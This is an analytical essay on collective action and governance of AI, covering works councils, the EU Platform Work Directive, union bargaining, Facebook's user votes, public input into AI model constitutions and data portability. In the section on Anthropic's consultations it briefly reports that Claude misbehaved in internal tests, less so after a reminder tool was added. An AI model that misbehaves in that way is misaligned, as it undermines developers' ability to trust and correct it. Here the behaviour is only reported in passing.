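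People often cite this case to show that someone may vote for a rule yet do what it would forbid when it isn't in place. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling quoted only the player's remark, which is weaker evidence than a ballot, but it shows the same reasoning as that of parents who bought AI and would have preferred a ban.

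A rule can also change what people infer from a choice. Schelling observed that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look cowardly, while nobody thought a baseball player timid for wearing one that his league required. An employee who declines to use AI may similarly look stubborn or slow, but if her profession required certain work to be done without AI, people would see her as following the rules.

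The player thought that nobody would mind a helmet rule, but some people would mind a ban on AI. Nozick discusses a similar problem with charity. He accepts that people may favour compulsory giving although they wouldn't give alone, because they don't want to be suckers or to lose ground to competitors who keep their money. He proposes a contract in which each person promises to give as long as the others do. Some people would still refuse, whatever the others did. They are not free riders, because they don't want what the giving would achieve, and Nozick thinks that forcing them to pay would violate their rights. The 12 families in the class could sign such a contract and leave the other nine alone, whereas a ban on AI for the whole class would coerce the nine.

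Some of the nine may have good reasons to refuse. A dyslexic pupil might depend on a system that reads aloud to her and answers her questions about the text, and a ban would take it away so that other families could have the class they want. An exemption could solve her problem, but other families may refuse simply because they like AI. If only individual options count, their losses have to be weighed against the majority's gains. A follower of Pettit could reply that a rule need not dominate the families who oppose it, provided they have an equal share of control over whoever makes it. Nozick would not accept that a vote gives the majority the right to impose a ban. This dispute would remain even if a survey showed how many families would lose from a ban and how much they would lose.

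Collective control can also harm people outside the group. Schelling warned that those who learn to act together may be racketeers or businesses forming a monopoly. If RealPage's critics are right, landlords used its software to stop undercutting one another, which solved their collective problem at their tenants' expense.

When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it reduced the coercion by exempting players who had already signed professional contracts. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997. By then, most of the league's players had signed their first professional contracts knowing that they would have to wear one.

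## Works councils, collective bargaining and labour law

The British couriers had to announce a strike before a delivery company offered to meet them. Some employees in Germany have an easier route because their firm has a works council, a body they elect, with legal rights to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. These rights hold even if the employer could easily replace its staff.

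### Five kinds of power over a scheduling system

Suppose a supermarket wants software to write its staff's shifts. At the moment a manager posts them two weeks ahead. The software would forecast each day's sales and post the shifts the evening before, which would save €10,000 a month because fewer people would stand around at quiet times. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the staff have only a right to information, the store tells them how the software sets shifts and what data it uses, and then switches it on. They can't stop it from doing so, but a cashier who learns that the software gives fewer hours to people who turn down Sundays can plan around it. She might also challenge the rule in court, as the unions in Bologna did with Deliveroo's ranking.

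A right to consultation means the store must ask staff for their views before it decides. It can still ignore those views, so consultation helps mainly when managers have overlooked something. They may not know, for example, that a dozen cashiers would resign because they can't find childcare at a day's notice.

Staff can argue more effectively if an expert examines the system for them. Suppose she finds that nearly all the savings come from better forecasts, and that the store would still save €9,700 a month if it posted shifts a week ahead. The store would probably agree to do so, because it would lose only €300 a month and its staff would be much happier.

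If the staff want to keep two weeks' notice and this would reduce the savings to €8,000, a good argument is unlikely to be enough. They need the power to bargain, which obliges the store to negotiate and lets them offer something in return or threaten to strike. American employers must bargain over working hours with a union that represents their staff. But if the talks reach a genuine deadlock, an employer can generally impose its final offer, so the outcome depends on leverage.

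The strongest power staff representatives can have is a right of consent, which means the store cannot start using the software until they agree or a neutral body settles the dispute.

| Power | What the store must do | What happens if they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | explain how the software sets shifts | the store goes ahead |
| **Consultation** | hear the staff before it decides | the store goes ahead |
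| **Expert advice** | let a specialist examine the system | the store goes ahead, but the staff can challenge its claims |
| **Bargaining** | negotiate | the staff can strike, and the store may impose its final offer |
| **Consent** | reach an agreement | the software waits until a neutral body decides |

A German works council has most of these powers. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, lists them in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026). The works council can call in outside experts at the employer's expense, and the employer must inform and consult it about how technology changes people's work. The employer also needs the council's consent to set the start and end of the working day, and to introduce any system that could monitor staff. According to the law firm Freshfields, this applies even if the employer doesn't plan to use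 the system for monitoring. A works council can't call a strike, however, because only unions can.

If a works council and an employer can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and whose decision is binding. The CHRO Association therefore exaggerates slightly when it describes works councils as holding "a veto, not just a voice", since the employer has to wait for the committee's decision but may win.

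Delay alone can change the outcome. Suppose the supermarket would use the software for 24 months, and the works council insists on two weeks' notice. If the store agrees at once, it saves 24 × €8,000, or €192,000. If it refuses and the committee rules entirely in its favour after *m* months, it saves (24 − *m*) × €10,000. With a delay of one month, refusing saves €230,000, so the store does better to refuse. With a delay of six months, refusing saves only €180,000, so the store does better to agree, even though it is certain to win. The two options save the same amount when the delay is 4.8 months.

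This also explains why some employers dislike consent rights. The calculation includes what two weeks' notice costs the store but not what that notice is worth to the staff, so a works council could use the same delay to win something its members barely wanted.

### Evidence that consultation helps

Milanez (2025), in the OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested whether consultation can lead to designs that suit both employers and workers. She ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. They tried out a simulated algorithmic management system in which different design features affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the features and tried to agree on a set. Milanez found that such discussions can produce a design that participants think would preserve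 the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. That is stronger than what Milanez found, because both results are participants' judgements about a simulated system, not measurements from a factory floor. People may also find it easier to compromise over a simulation, since no manager's bonus or worker's preferred shift is at stake.

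All three firms were German manufacturers, and the works council representatives who took part were probably used to negotiating with managers. A works council can also normally refuse its consent to a real system, so managers in such firms have good reason to take its views seriously. A supermarket whose staff have no representatives could hold the same discussion, but its staff would lack this experience and power. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other industries and countries. For now, it shows that a compromise on design can exist, when managers might otherwise assume that any improvement for workers must reduce output.

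In the latest round of a much larger survey, the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, questioned 440 companies with more than 50 employees. In over 230 of them, it interviewed both the management and the chair of the works council. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, the share of firms using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62% within a year, and a quarter used or were testing it in human resources. About 40% were considering replacing staff with AI. So far, though, more than 80% had used the capacity freed by AI to improve their products and services, and almost three-quarters had used it to reduce overtime.

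Management had actively involved the works council from the outset in about 53% of cases. In these firms, reports that AI had made employees' work more intense were less common. The works councils may not have caused this difference, because a manager who gets on well with staff is more likely both to involve their representatives early and to choose software that doesn't wear people out. The researchers also seem to have heard from works council chairs rather than directly from ordinary employees, and a chair who helped to introduce a system may judge it more favourably than someone who has to work with it.

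Only 53% of the works councils were actively involved from the start, even though German law gives them some of the strongest rights in the world. A works council that hears about a system after the firm has bought it can still refuse consent, but by then changing the design may be expensive.

Works councils with the same rights can achieve different results. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works council initiatives on AI in three German information technology and telecommunications companies to find out under what conditions workers gain influence. The Works Constitution Act applies to all three, so it can't explain why one initiative does better than another.

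Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) compared cases from several continents, including agreements at Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany, in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO). They found that negotiations seemed to be more effective where employers could not easily escape them, where institutions supported collective voice, and where unions also represented people outside the core workforce.

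The condition about escape applies Hirschman's idea of exit to the employer. Suppose the supermarket's works council wins two weeks' notice of shifts for everyone, and the store responds by hiring an agency to stack its shelves at night. If the agency has no works council, it can tell its staff their shifts only the evening before. The agreement still stands, but it covers fewer people. Outsourcing would be less attractive if a union also organised the agency's workers, or if the law set a minimum notice period for all workers.

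Doellgast and colleagues draw mostly on interviews, documents and earlier research, so they can show how these conditions worked in particular cases but not how much each one matters. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the effect of worker voice on firms' use of AI as largely unstudied.

Worker representatives can also reach an agreement without consent rights. An earlier study by Doellgast and two co-authors compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. Greco (2023) reports that worker representatives in both countries protected employees' privacy. Doellgast commented that countries can reach this result in different ways, but she considers legal rights crucial in any case.

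### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave platform workers some of these powers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive would have helped someone like Arda, the Turkish courier whose score fell for no stated reason, if he had lived in an EU country that had put it into practice.

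The directive entitles such a courier to know how automated systems evaluate his work. Only a human can decide to suspend him or close his account, and the platform must give him the reasons in writing. He can ask for a human review of that decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Platforms also may not process personal data to predict whether he will join a union or go on strike.

Reviews of this kind could correct a lot of mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli mention a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing, but only after losing access to their work. Requiring a human to decide beforehand could spare some workers this, provided that the human doesn't just approve whatever the software recommends.

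A review reopens one courier's account but doesn't change the rule that closed it, whereas workers can use collective rights to address the rule itself. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives, though not to get their consent, before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for one if the cost is reasonable. Under these rules, Deliveroo would have had to discuss a ranking like the one in Bologna with riders' representatives in advance, and they could have asked how it would treat a strike.

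Only people with an employment relationship have the right to consultation, and many platforms classify their workers as self-employed. The directive therefore also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five workers as independent contractors. A genuinely self-employed courier can ask why the app suspended him, but has no right to a representative whom the company must consult about its software.

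Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 1 December only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, Madata.GR's *Νέο νομοσχέδιο στη Βουλή για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πλατφόρμες εργασίας* (2026) reported that Greece's parliament had since passed transparency rules for platforms' algorithms. The Commission urged the rest to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

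The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting a directive into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive that protects whistleblowers, a small sum for a government of that size. Platforms can face much larger fines under existing law. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

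### The planned Quality Jobs Act and its critics

The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover a supermarket cashier, because she doesn't work through a platform. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces. Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible for the act, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026, but it had not done so as of 5 December.

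If the Commission adopted the text, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to approve it. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, almost five years before the deadline that most countries missed. At that pace, a law proposed this month would reach workplaces at the end of 2031, by which time many firms will have replaced their software several times.

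EU law already provides some of the protection the cashier might need. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using an AI system that it classes as high-risk. But Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, points out that most of the management tools in the OECD's survey of firms are not AI. If the supermarket's software follows a fixed formula, the Act may not apply, though the formula can disrupt the cashier's week just as badly. Data protection law covers her personal data in either case, but Aloisi and De Stefano object that a system can fully comply with that law and still set unfair shifts or unreasonable targets.

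Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to apply to any such system, whatever technology it uses. Workers and their representatives would have a right to know which systems their employer uses and the criteria used for important decisions. Employers would have to assess the risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and take responsibility for software they buy. Aloisi and De Stefano would also ban monitoring union activity. Above all, they want collective bargaining over whether and how a firm introduces a system, because staff who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence.

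Unions want binding rules too. Kirton-Darling argues in *Europe’s Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that firms still restructure without involving their workers, and that the Act should tie industrial investment to enforceable standards on bargaining and training. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the joint Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will lead the EU to water down the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

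European employers' federations have generally opposed further legislation. They argue that data protection law, the AI Act and health and safety rules already cover the main risks, and that further duties would slow European firms' adoption of useful technology. A small shop that buys a scheduling app can't easily assess the app's risks to equality, health and collective rights. Larger firms have different worries. The CHRO Association warns that a badly drafted works agreement can commit a company to terms that are hard to uphold. It advises its members to write agreements that cover categories of AI use rather than named products, because firms soon replace the products.

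That advice partly answers the objection about speed. If the supermarket's agreement covers "software that sets working hours", the store can change suppliers without starting again, provided it gives the agreed notice. Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute accepts that consultation sometimes delays a new system, but considers the time well spent. The CHRO Association partly agrees. It tells employers to involve works councils early, and says that councils that help to introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. But its members have a reason to prefer cooperation when they can't proceed without consent, so this doesn't show that they would consult anyone if the law didn't require it.

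### A contract in Hollywood and a veto in California

American workers mostly have to get limits on AI by bargaining. The best-known example is the agreement that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' strike in September 2023, after almost five months, and ran until May 2026. Studios could still use AI, but the agreement stated that AI-generated text does not count as literary material or source material, so a studio could not hand a writer an AI draft, call her work a rewrite and pay her less for it. A writer could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require her to. The studio also had to tell her if any material it gave her came from AI.

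These clauses let the writers keep some choice over their own tools and protected their credits and pay. They did not give the writers a say in how many scripts the studios would order or which AI systems the studios would build. The agreement also left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they could not. Because the agreement had an end date, the writers had to bargain again less than three years later, when AI could write far better than in 2023. A statutory right has no end date, although a legislature can repeal it.

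Nearly everyone who wrote for the big studios belonged to the writers' union, but only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States are union members. An employer whose staff have no union has no duty to negotiate about software. In the OECD's survey, 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law. Labour law probably explains some of it, but American employers can also dismiss people more easily than European ones, with or without software, and the survey alone is not enough to separate the effect of unions and works councils from such differences.

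California's legislature tried to give some rights to workers without a union. In 2025 it passed Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". Employers would have had to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions about their jobs. They could not have disciplined or dismissed anyone based solely on such a system, and a human would have had to review any such decision based mainly on one. Unions backed the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it as costly and too broad.

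Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about unregulated systems, but objected that the bill would require firms to give notice of even harmless tools and would restrict useful ones too broadly. Notice is the weakest of the powers in the supermarket example, since it leaves the employer free to go ahead. His objection to the notice requirement suggests that American workers will find it much harder to win a right to consultation or consent.

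### Workplaces without representatives

Worker organisation is weak in Germany as well as the United States. A German trade union federation study found that only 7% of eligible firms have a works council, according to *German Companies Actively Thwart Works Councils as EU Pay Deadline Slips* (2026). Large firms are much more likely to have one, so the share of employees with a works council is several times higher. But most German firms could introduce the scheduling software without anyone's consent, because the law gives the right of consent to the works council, not to individual employees.

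German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Everyone on the staff benefits from the council, but whoever organises the election may annoy the employer. This is Olson's free-riding problem again. The law protects organisers against dismissal, which reduces their risk but doesn't remove it.

Laws can give individuals some powers even if they have not organised. A single courier can receive an explanation and ask for a review, and under the Platform Work Directive a platform must inform workers directly about changes to its systems if they have no representatives. Bargaining and consent, however, require somebody who can speak for the group and bind it to an agreement. Legislators can also set a rule for everybody, such as two weeks' notice of shifts. This would protect the cashiers in every supermarket, including those who would have preferred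 more money and less notice.

Ernesto Klengel directs a labour law institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation, which has close ties to German unions. Klengel (2026) writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that standards that apply across firms will become essential. A works council in a medium-sized firm deals with the same few software suppliers as hundreds of others, so it makes little sense for each council to work out separately what a scheduling system does.

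### Workers who start using AI on their own

When staff bring AI to work themselves, employers have no system to announce or negotiate over. *AI-related demands regarding the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the Swiss union syndicom's demands to technology employers. A study the union had commissioned found that most employees in the sector already used AI applications at work. A union in this position has to bargain about tools that many of its members rely on and may not want to give up.

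Suppose 20 people at an insurer each write 30 letters a day. Twelve of them start using a chatbot and reach 40, and their manager, who sees that the average has risen to 36, makes 36 the target for everyone. The other eight now fall short unless they use a chatbot too. None of the twelve wanted a higher target, and perhaps they had hoped to go home earlier. If the works council had discussed the chatbot beforehand, it could have asked for a promise that the target would stay at 30 for a year. By the time the manager raises the target, the insurer already has the extra letters and less reason to offer anything in return.

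German law also gives works councils fewer rights over general-purpose tools. The law firm Covington (2026) contrasts software that selects employees for redundancy, where the selection rules can need the works council's consent, with an assistant that merely answers questions. Yet people can gradually hand decisions to an assistant, as Oberman's driver did. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* presents a project that distinguishes technology that assists people from technology they delegate to, and proposes plans and checklists to involve works councils earlier. A works council that approved a chatbot for drafting letters might check a year later whether staff still decided the content.

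The Labour Court in Hamburg considered such a case in January 2024. An employer wanted its staff to use ChatGPT for work, but did not install it. Staff used it in a web browser through private accounts they had set up. The works council asked for an interim order to stop this until the employer had obtained the council's consent, and the court refused. It regarded the rules on using ChatGPT as instructions about how to do the work, which do not need consent. It also found that the employer could not use ChatGPT to monitor staff, because the employer had no access to their private accounts.

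This was an urgent ruling by a lower court, so other courts may decide differently. Its reasoning is sensible on monitoring, since staff had less to fear from a manager who couldn't see what they typed. But staff also faced the risk that their targets might rise once their colleagues used the tool. If the employer had instead bought company accounts with records that managers could read, it would have needed the works council's consent, and the council could have asked for a limit on targets in return.

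## Votes, portability and AI representatives for users and citizens

The works council in Hamburg could take the employer to court over ChatGPT, but it had no way to bargain with OpenAI, which decides how ChatGPT behaves. People who use AI at home, or who live in a town where others use it, often have no employer to bargain with either. One way to give them a say is to let users vote on a provider's rules. Facebook tried this long before chatbots became popular.

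### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left. When users protested, the company offered them a vote on future rules, which would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part (Facebook, 2009). It kept product decisions for itself, so users could vote on the privacy policy but not on whether to launch a new feature.

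Under the system described by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Facebook posted each draft for comment. If more than 7,000 comments arrived, users had a week to vote. Only two of the eleven drafts subject to this threshold passed it. Facebook had also held a vote on the new system itself in April 2009, without requiring any comments first.

Ortutay (2009), writing for the Associated Press, reported the turnout in Facebook's first vote. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the second result, and Schrage (2012) announced the third for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

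| Vote | People who voted | Share of active users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2009** | more than 600,000 | about 0.3% | 74% for the new rules |
| **June 2012** | 342,632 | about 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules |
| **December 2012** | 668,872 | about 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old rules |

Facebook adopted the rules it had proposed after all three votes, although voters had agreed with it only the first time. The rules it adopted in December 2012 abolished the votes.

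Under Facebook's 30% threshold, about 318 million people would have had to take part in that last vote to bind the company, more than twice as many as had voted in the American presidential election a month earlier. Turnout was so low that even a 1% threshold would have required about sixteen times as many voters.

Some users apparently never knew they could vote. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments posted around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. One user said that over 99% of his friends had no idea the vote was happening, and others found Facebook's message in a spam folder after voting had closed. Schrage says the company emailed users and put notices in their news feeds. Both accounts may be true, since users can easily miss an email that goes to spam. Many commenters also pasted in ready-made declarations forbidding Facebook to use their data commercially,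 as if these would bind the company.

Free riding would probably have kept turnout low even with better notice, since a user had to read two long legal documents to cast one vote among a billion.

Abolishing the threshold would have let the 589,141 people who wanted to keep the old rules decide for everyone else, even though they were probably unusually worried about privacy. A random sample of 1,000 users would have shown what users in general thought to within about three percentage points, which the 668,872 votes could not do because the voters were volunteers.

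Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, distinguish affective voice from effective voice online. Affective voice is meant to move or persuade people, as a protest post is. Effective voice has a binding effect through a transparent process, as a vote can. They argue that online platforms offer plenty of affective voice and very little effective voice. A "mute" button, for example, changes what one person sees but leaves the community's rules unchanged.

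They suggest several ways to make voice effective, such as rules that bind administrators as well as users, a procedure for removing administrators, and permission for users to form blocs like parties or unions. Petitions could also have a known threshold at which somebody must act on them. In Madrid, the city council must consider any proposal on its online platform that 1% of the population supports. The threshold can reasonably be lower for a duty to consider a proposal than for a duty to adopt it. Facebook's votes formally gave users effective voice, but none came close to the required threshold, so in practice they were opinion polls that the company could ignore.

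Frey and Schneider raise the Facebook case as an objection to their own proposals, and reply that participation depends on the context and on whether people think it will matter. That is fair, but it means the case for user votes rests mostly on smaller communities. For example, when the founder of the Python programming language gave up leading it, its developers chose by referendum to be run by an elected board. Unlike most Facebook users, they knew the project well and did much of its work.

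### Public input into the rules for AI models

AI companies have mostly consulted small panels instead of holding public votes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a document of principles used to train a model. On Polis, an online deliberation platform, participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. The researchers then trained a language model on the result (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

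*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that about half of the principles the public wrote overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri stresses the half that differed, but the public did not necessarily disagree with Anthropic there, because a principle can be missing from one document without contradicting anything in it.

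Abiri makes a stronger point about the 79-page constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, which he says doesn't mention the experiment or incorporate any of its lessons. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In Abiri's view, publishing the rules makes them transparent but doesn't make their authors answerable to the people affected.

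OpenAI went further in one respect by using public input to change its actual rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposals, then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

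*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have not meaningfully adopted efforts to make alignment democratic. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which asked a thousand people for their opinions, though they had no power over the outcome. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. In follow-up work, OpenAI says it let participants write their own criteria for a good answer but did not show those criteria to anyone else, so participants could not persuade one another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

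OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not treating the rankings as binding. Participants judged each answer separately, so someone who approved of an erotic story might not have thought about how the same rule would affect children. That problem is a reason to give a panel more time and information, as a citizens' assembly does, but not necessarily to leave the decision to the company. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect its members from pressure, but a company could still ignore them unless a contract or law obliged it to comply.

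Less formal consultation can also change a company's work. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A discussion of how mentors act as an outside conscience led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and Claude then misbehaved less in several internal tests. But Anthropic only hopes that such conversations "might inform" the constitution, so a group that objected to a passage would have no way to remove it.

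A government that builds its own model could bind itself more easily. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses Denmark as its example and argues that the designers of any process that involves citizens should specify whether citizens have authority or are only consulted. Where people still disagree after discussing a rule, the model's constitution would mark the rule as contested and print the minority's version beside the majority's, with equal standing. Later readers could then see whether the same group kept losing.

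Beltoft and colleagues also used a simulation to test whether people acting in bad faith could ruin the document. The document remained stable even when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deliberating body's members acted in good faith. The researchers assumed this good faith and didn't show how to find such members. If a government could appoint its supporters to the body, honest contributions from the public would offer little protection.

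*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that a model may be aligned with what people want even if they have no control over it. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them and how their input changes the outcome. By this standard, 80% agreement reflects well on OpenAI's rules but shows very little about the public's power over them.

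### Moving data and keeping contacts

Users who can't bind a company could still leave it, and two kinds of rule make leaving easier. Portability lets people take their data to another service. Interoperability lets people on different services interact, so someone who changes email provider can still write to everyone she knows. Without it, someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with the people who stay.

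Portability and interoperability help with different kinds of lock-in. Portability would help the man who had told Gemini about his love of birds and didn't want to repeat it to Claude. It would do little for the students who stayed on TikTok because others did. With interoperability, they could follow their friends from another app, so they might leave more readily. But it would not give them a month in which nobody on campus used TikTok, which many had said they would pay for.

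EU law already gives users of AI assistants some portability. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally obtain the personal data they have provided to a service, in a format that other software can read. Regulators take this to include records of what a person did on the service, but not what the company inferred from them. The bird lover could take his messages, but perhaps not a profile of his tastes inferred by Gemini. The law doesn't require the new company to import anything.

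The Digital Markets Act imposes stronger duties on the largest platforms, which must give users continuous, real-time access to their data. It can apply to a virtual assistant only after the European Commission designates that particular service, and by the end of 2025 the Commission had designated none. The AI Act adds no right to portability. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives businesses some further help by requiring cloud services to let customers switch providers. It probably covers many AI services that firms use through the cloud. An insurer that moved its records under these rules would still have to test its instructions on the new model.

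The Digital Markets Act also requires designated messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Two better-known rivals, Signal and Threema, had already said they would not connect to WhatsApp because of privacy concerns, so forcing a large company to open its service does not ensure that competitors will join.

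Evidence from the telephone industry suggests that portability can discipline a company. Until 1993, an American business that changed its telephone provider had to give up its toll-free 800 number, which its customers might know by heart. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T lowered its margins on toll-free services once businesses could take their numbers with them. These businesses got a better deal without complaining. But prices are easy to compare, and AT&T's rivals were eager to offer lower ones. Portability would be less useful to people who object to something that every AI company does.

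Whether easier exit strengthens voice depends on how good a person's alternative already was. If a company replaces the government in Clark and colleagues' game, it gives in only to a user whom it needs and who could gain by leaving. Suppose a successful complaint is worth 0.8 to each of two users, after subtracting the effort of making it, and portability raises the value of leaving by 0.5.

| | Value of leaving before | What she does | Value of leaving after | What she does |
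|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User with an AI companion** | −0.3 | stays, and the company can ignore her | 0.2 | complains successfully |
| **Casual user** | 0.4 | complains successfully | 0.9 | leaves without complaining |

Portability gives the first user a voice, but it removes the second user's reason to use hers. A company that needed neither user would ignore both, and portability would only let them leave on better terms. That may still matter a great deal to someone who was stuck. The example assumes the first user can move something she values, which won't be true if her companion's manner came from the old company's model.

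Frey and Schneider quote Hirschman's warning that exit should be possible but not too easy or attractive as soon as an organisation starts to decline. This warning is hard to turn into a portability rule, because a law can't make leaving easy only for people who have already tried complaining. Deliberately making it hard to leave would mostly protect companies that treat their users badly.

Customers who can easily switch companies can also bargain as a group. In 2012 the British consumer organisation Which? signed up more than 280,000 households and invited energy suppliers to compete to offer them a special tariff. Each household could turn down the winning offer. An association of ChatGPT users could similarly ask AI companies to promise to keep old models available for two years, and recommend the company that made the best promise. Its request would be much more persuasive if members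 could take their chat histories with them when they switched.

### Rules that a group agrees before adoption

Daly (2026) argues in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that the people who depend on a school or a public agency should have a say in where it uses AI. If they decide before anyone has adopted a tool, they also avoid the pressure to keep up. A family that knows nobody else in the class will use AI for essays does not have to buy it to keep its child from falling behind.

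A pledge can achieve some of this without a ban. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so a parent who signs early doesn't risk having the only child without a phone.

The best threshold is not obvious. In the invented class of 21 families, each family got −2 if all used AI and 0 if none did. Suppose they now consider a pledge that takes effect once a set number have signed, and exactly that number sign.

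| Families needed | Payoff to each family that signs | Payoff to each family that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 18 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| 21 | 0 | nobody is left |

A low threshold is easy to reach but achieves little, and no other family has a reason to sign once 12 have signed. A threshold of 21 gives the signers the most, but it fails if even one family refuses. In the first two rows, the families that refuse do better than those that sign, which may annoy the signers enough to demand a rule for everybody.

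Such a rule ends the free riding but hurts families that really want AI. Suppose 15 of the 21 families would gain 2 each from a ban and the other six would lose 6 each. The ban would win a vote 15 to 6, although the total loss of 36 would exceed the total gain of 30. A school could reduce the losses by restricting AI only where one pupil's use puts pressure on the rest. It might forbid AI in graded essays, for instance, but let pupils ask it to explain a proof. ICML gave its reviewers some choice by drawing up two sets of rules, but competing pupils may not accept classmates being allowed to use AI when they aren't.

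School phone rules give some idea of how far a rule on AI would reach. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools with stricter or looser rules. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the school day, but the researchers found no evidence that they used them less overall or had better mental wellbeing. The schools had not adopted their rules at random, so the comparison can't establish what the rules caused. It does suggest that a school could more easily keep AI out of its exams than stop pupils from using it at home.

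A group that is still deciding can also make the rules with the people who will have to follow them. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* reports that six universities let students help make their AI rules. Students know better than administrators how they use chatbots when a deadline is near. But most students graduate within a few years, so unless a university repeats the process, its rules will soon apply mainly to people who had no part in making them.

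*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) notes that by 2019 a handful of American cities had banned their own departments from using facial recognition. In Phoenix, by contrast, residents complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a test when Waymo ran driverless cars on their streets. A city can fairly easily forbid its own police to buy software, but it may have no authority over a private company that operates on public roads.

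Police can get around even a clear ban on a technology by asking other forces to use it for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

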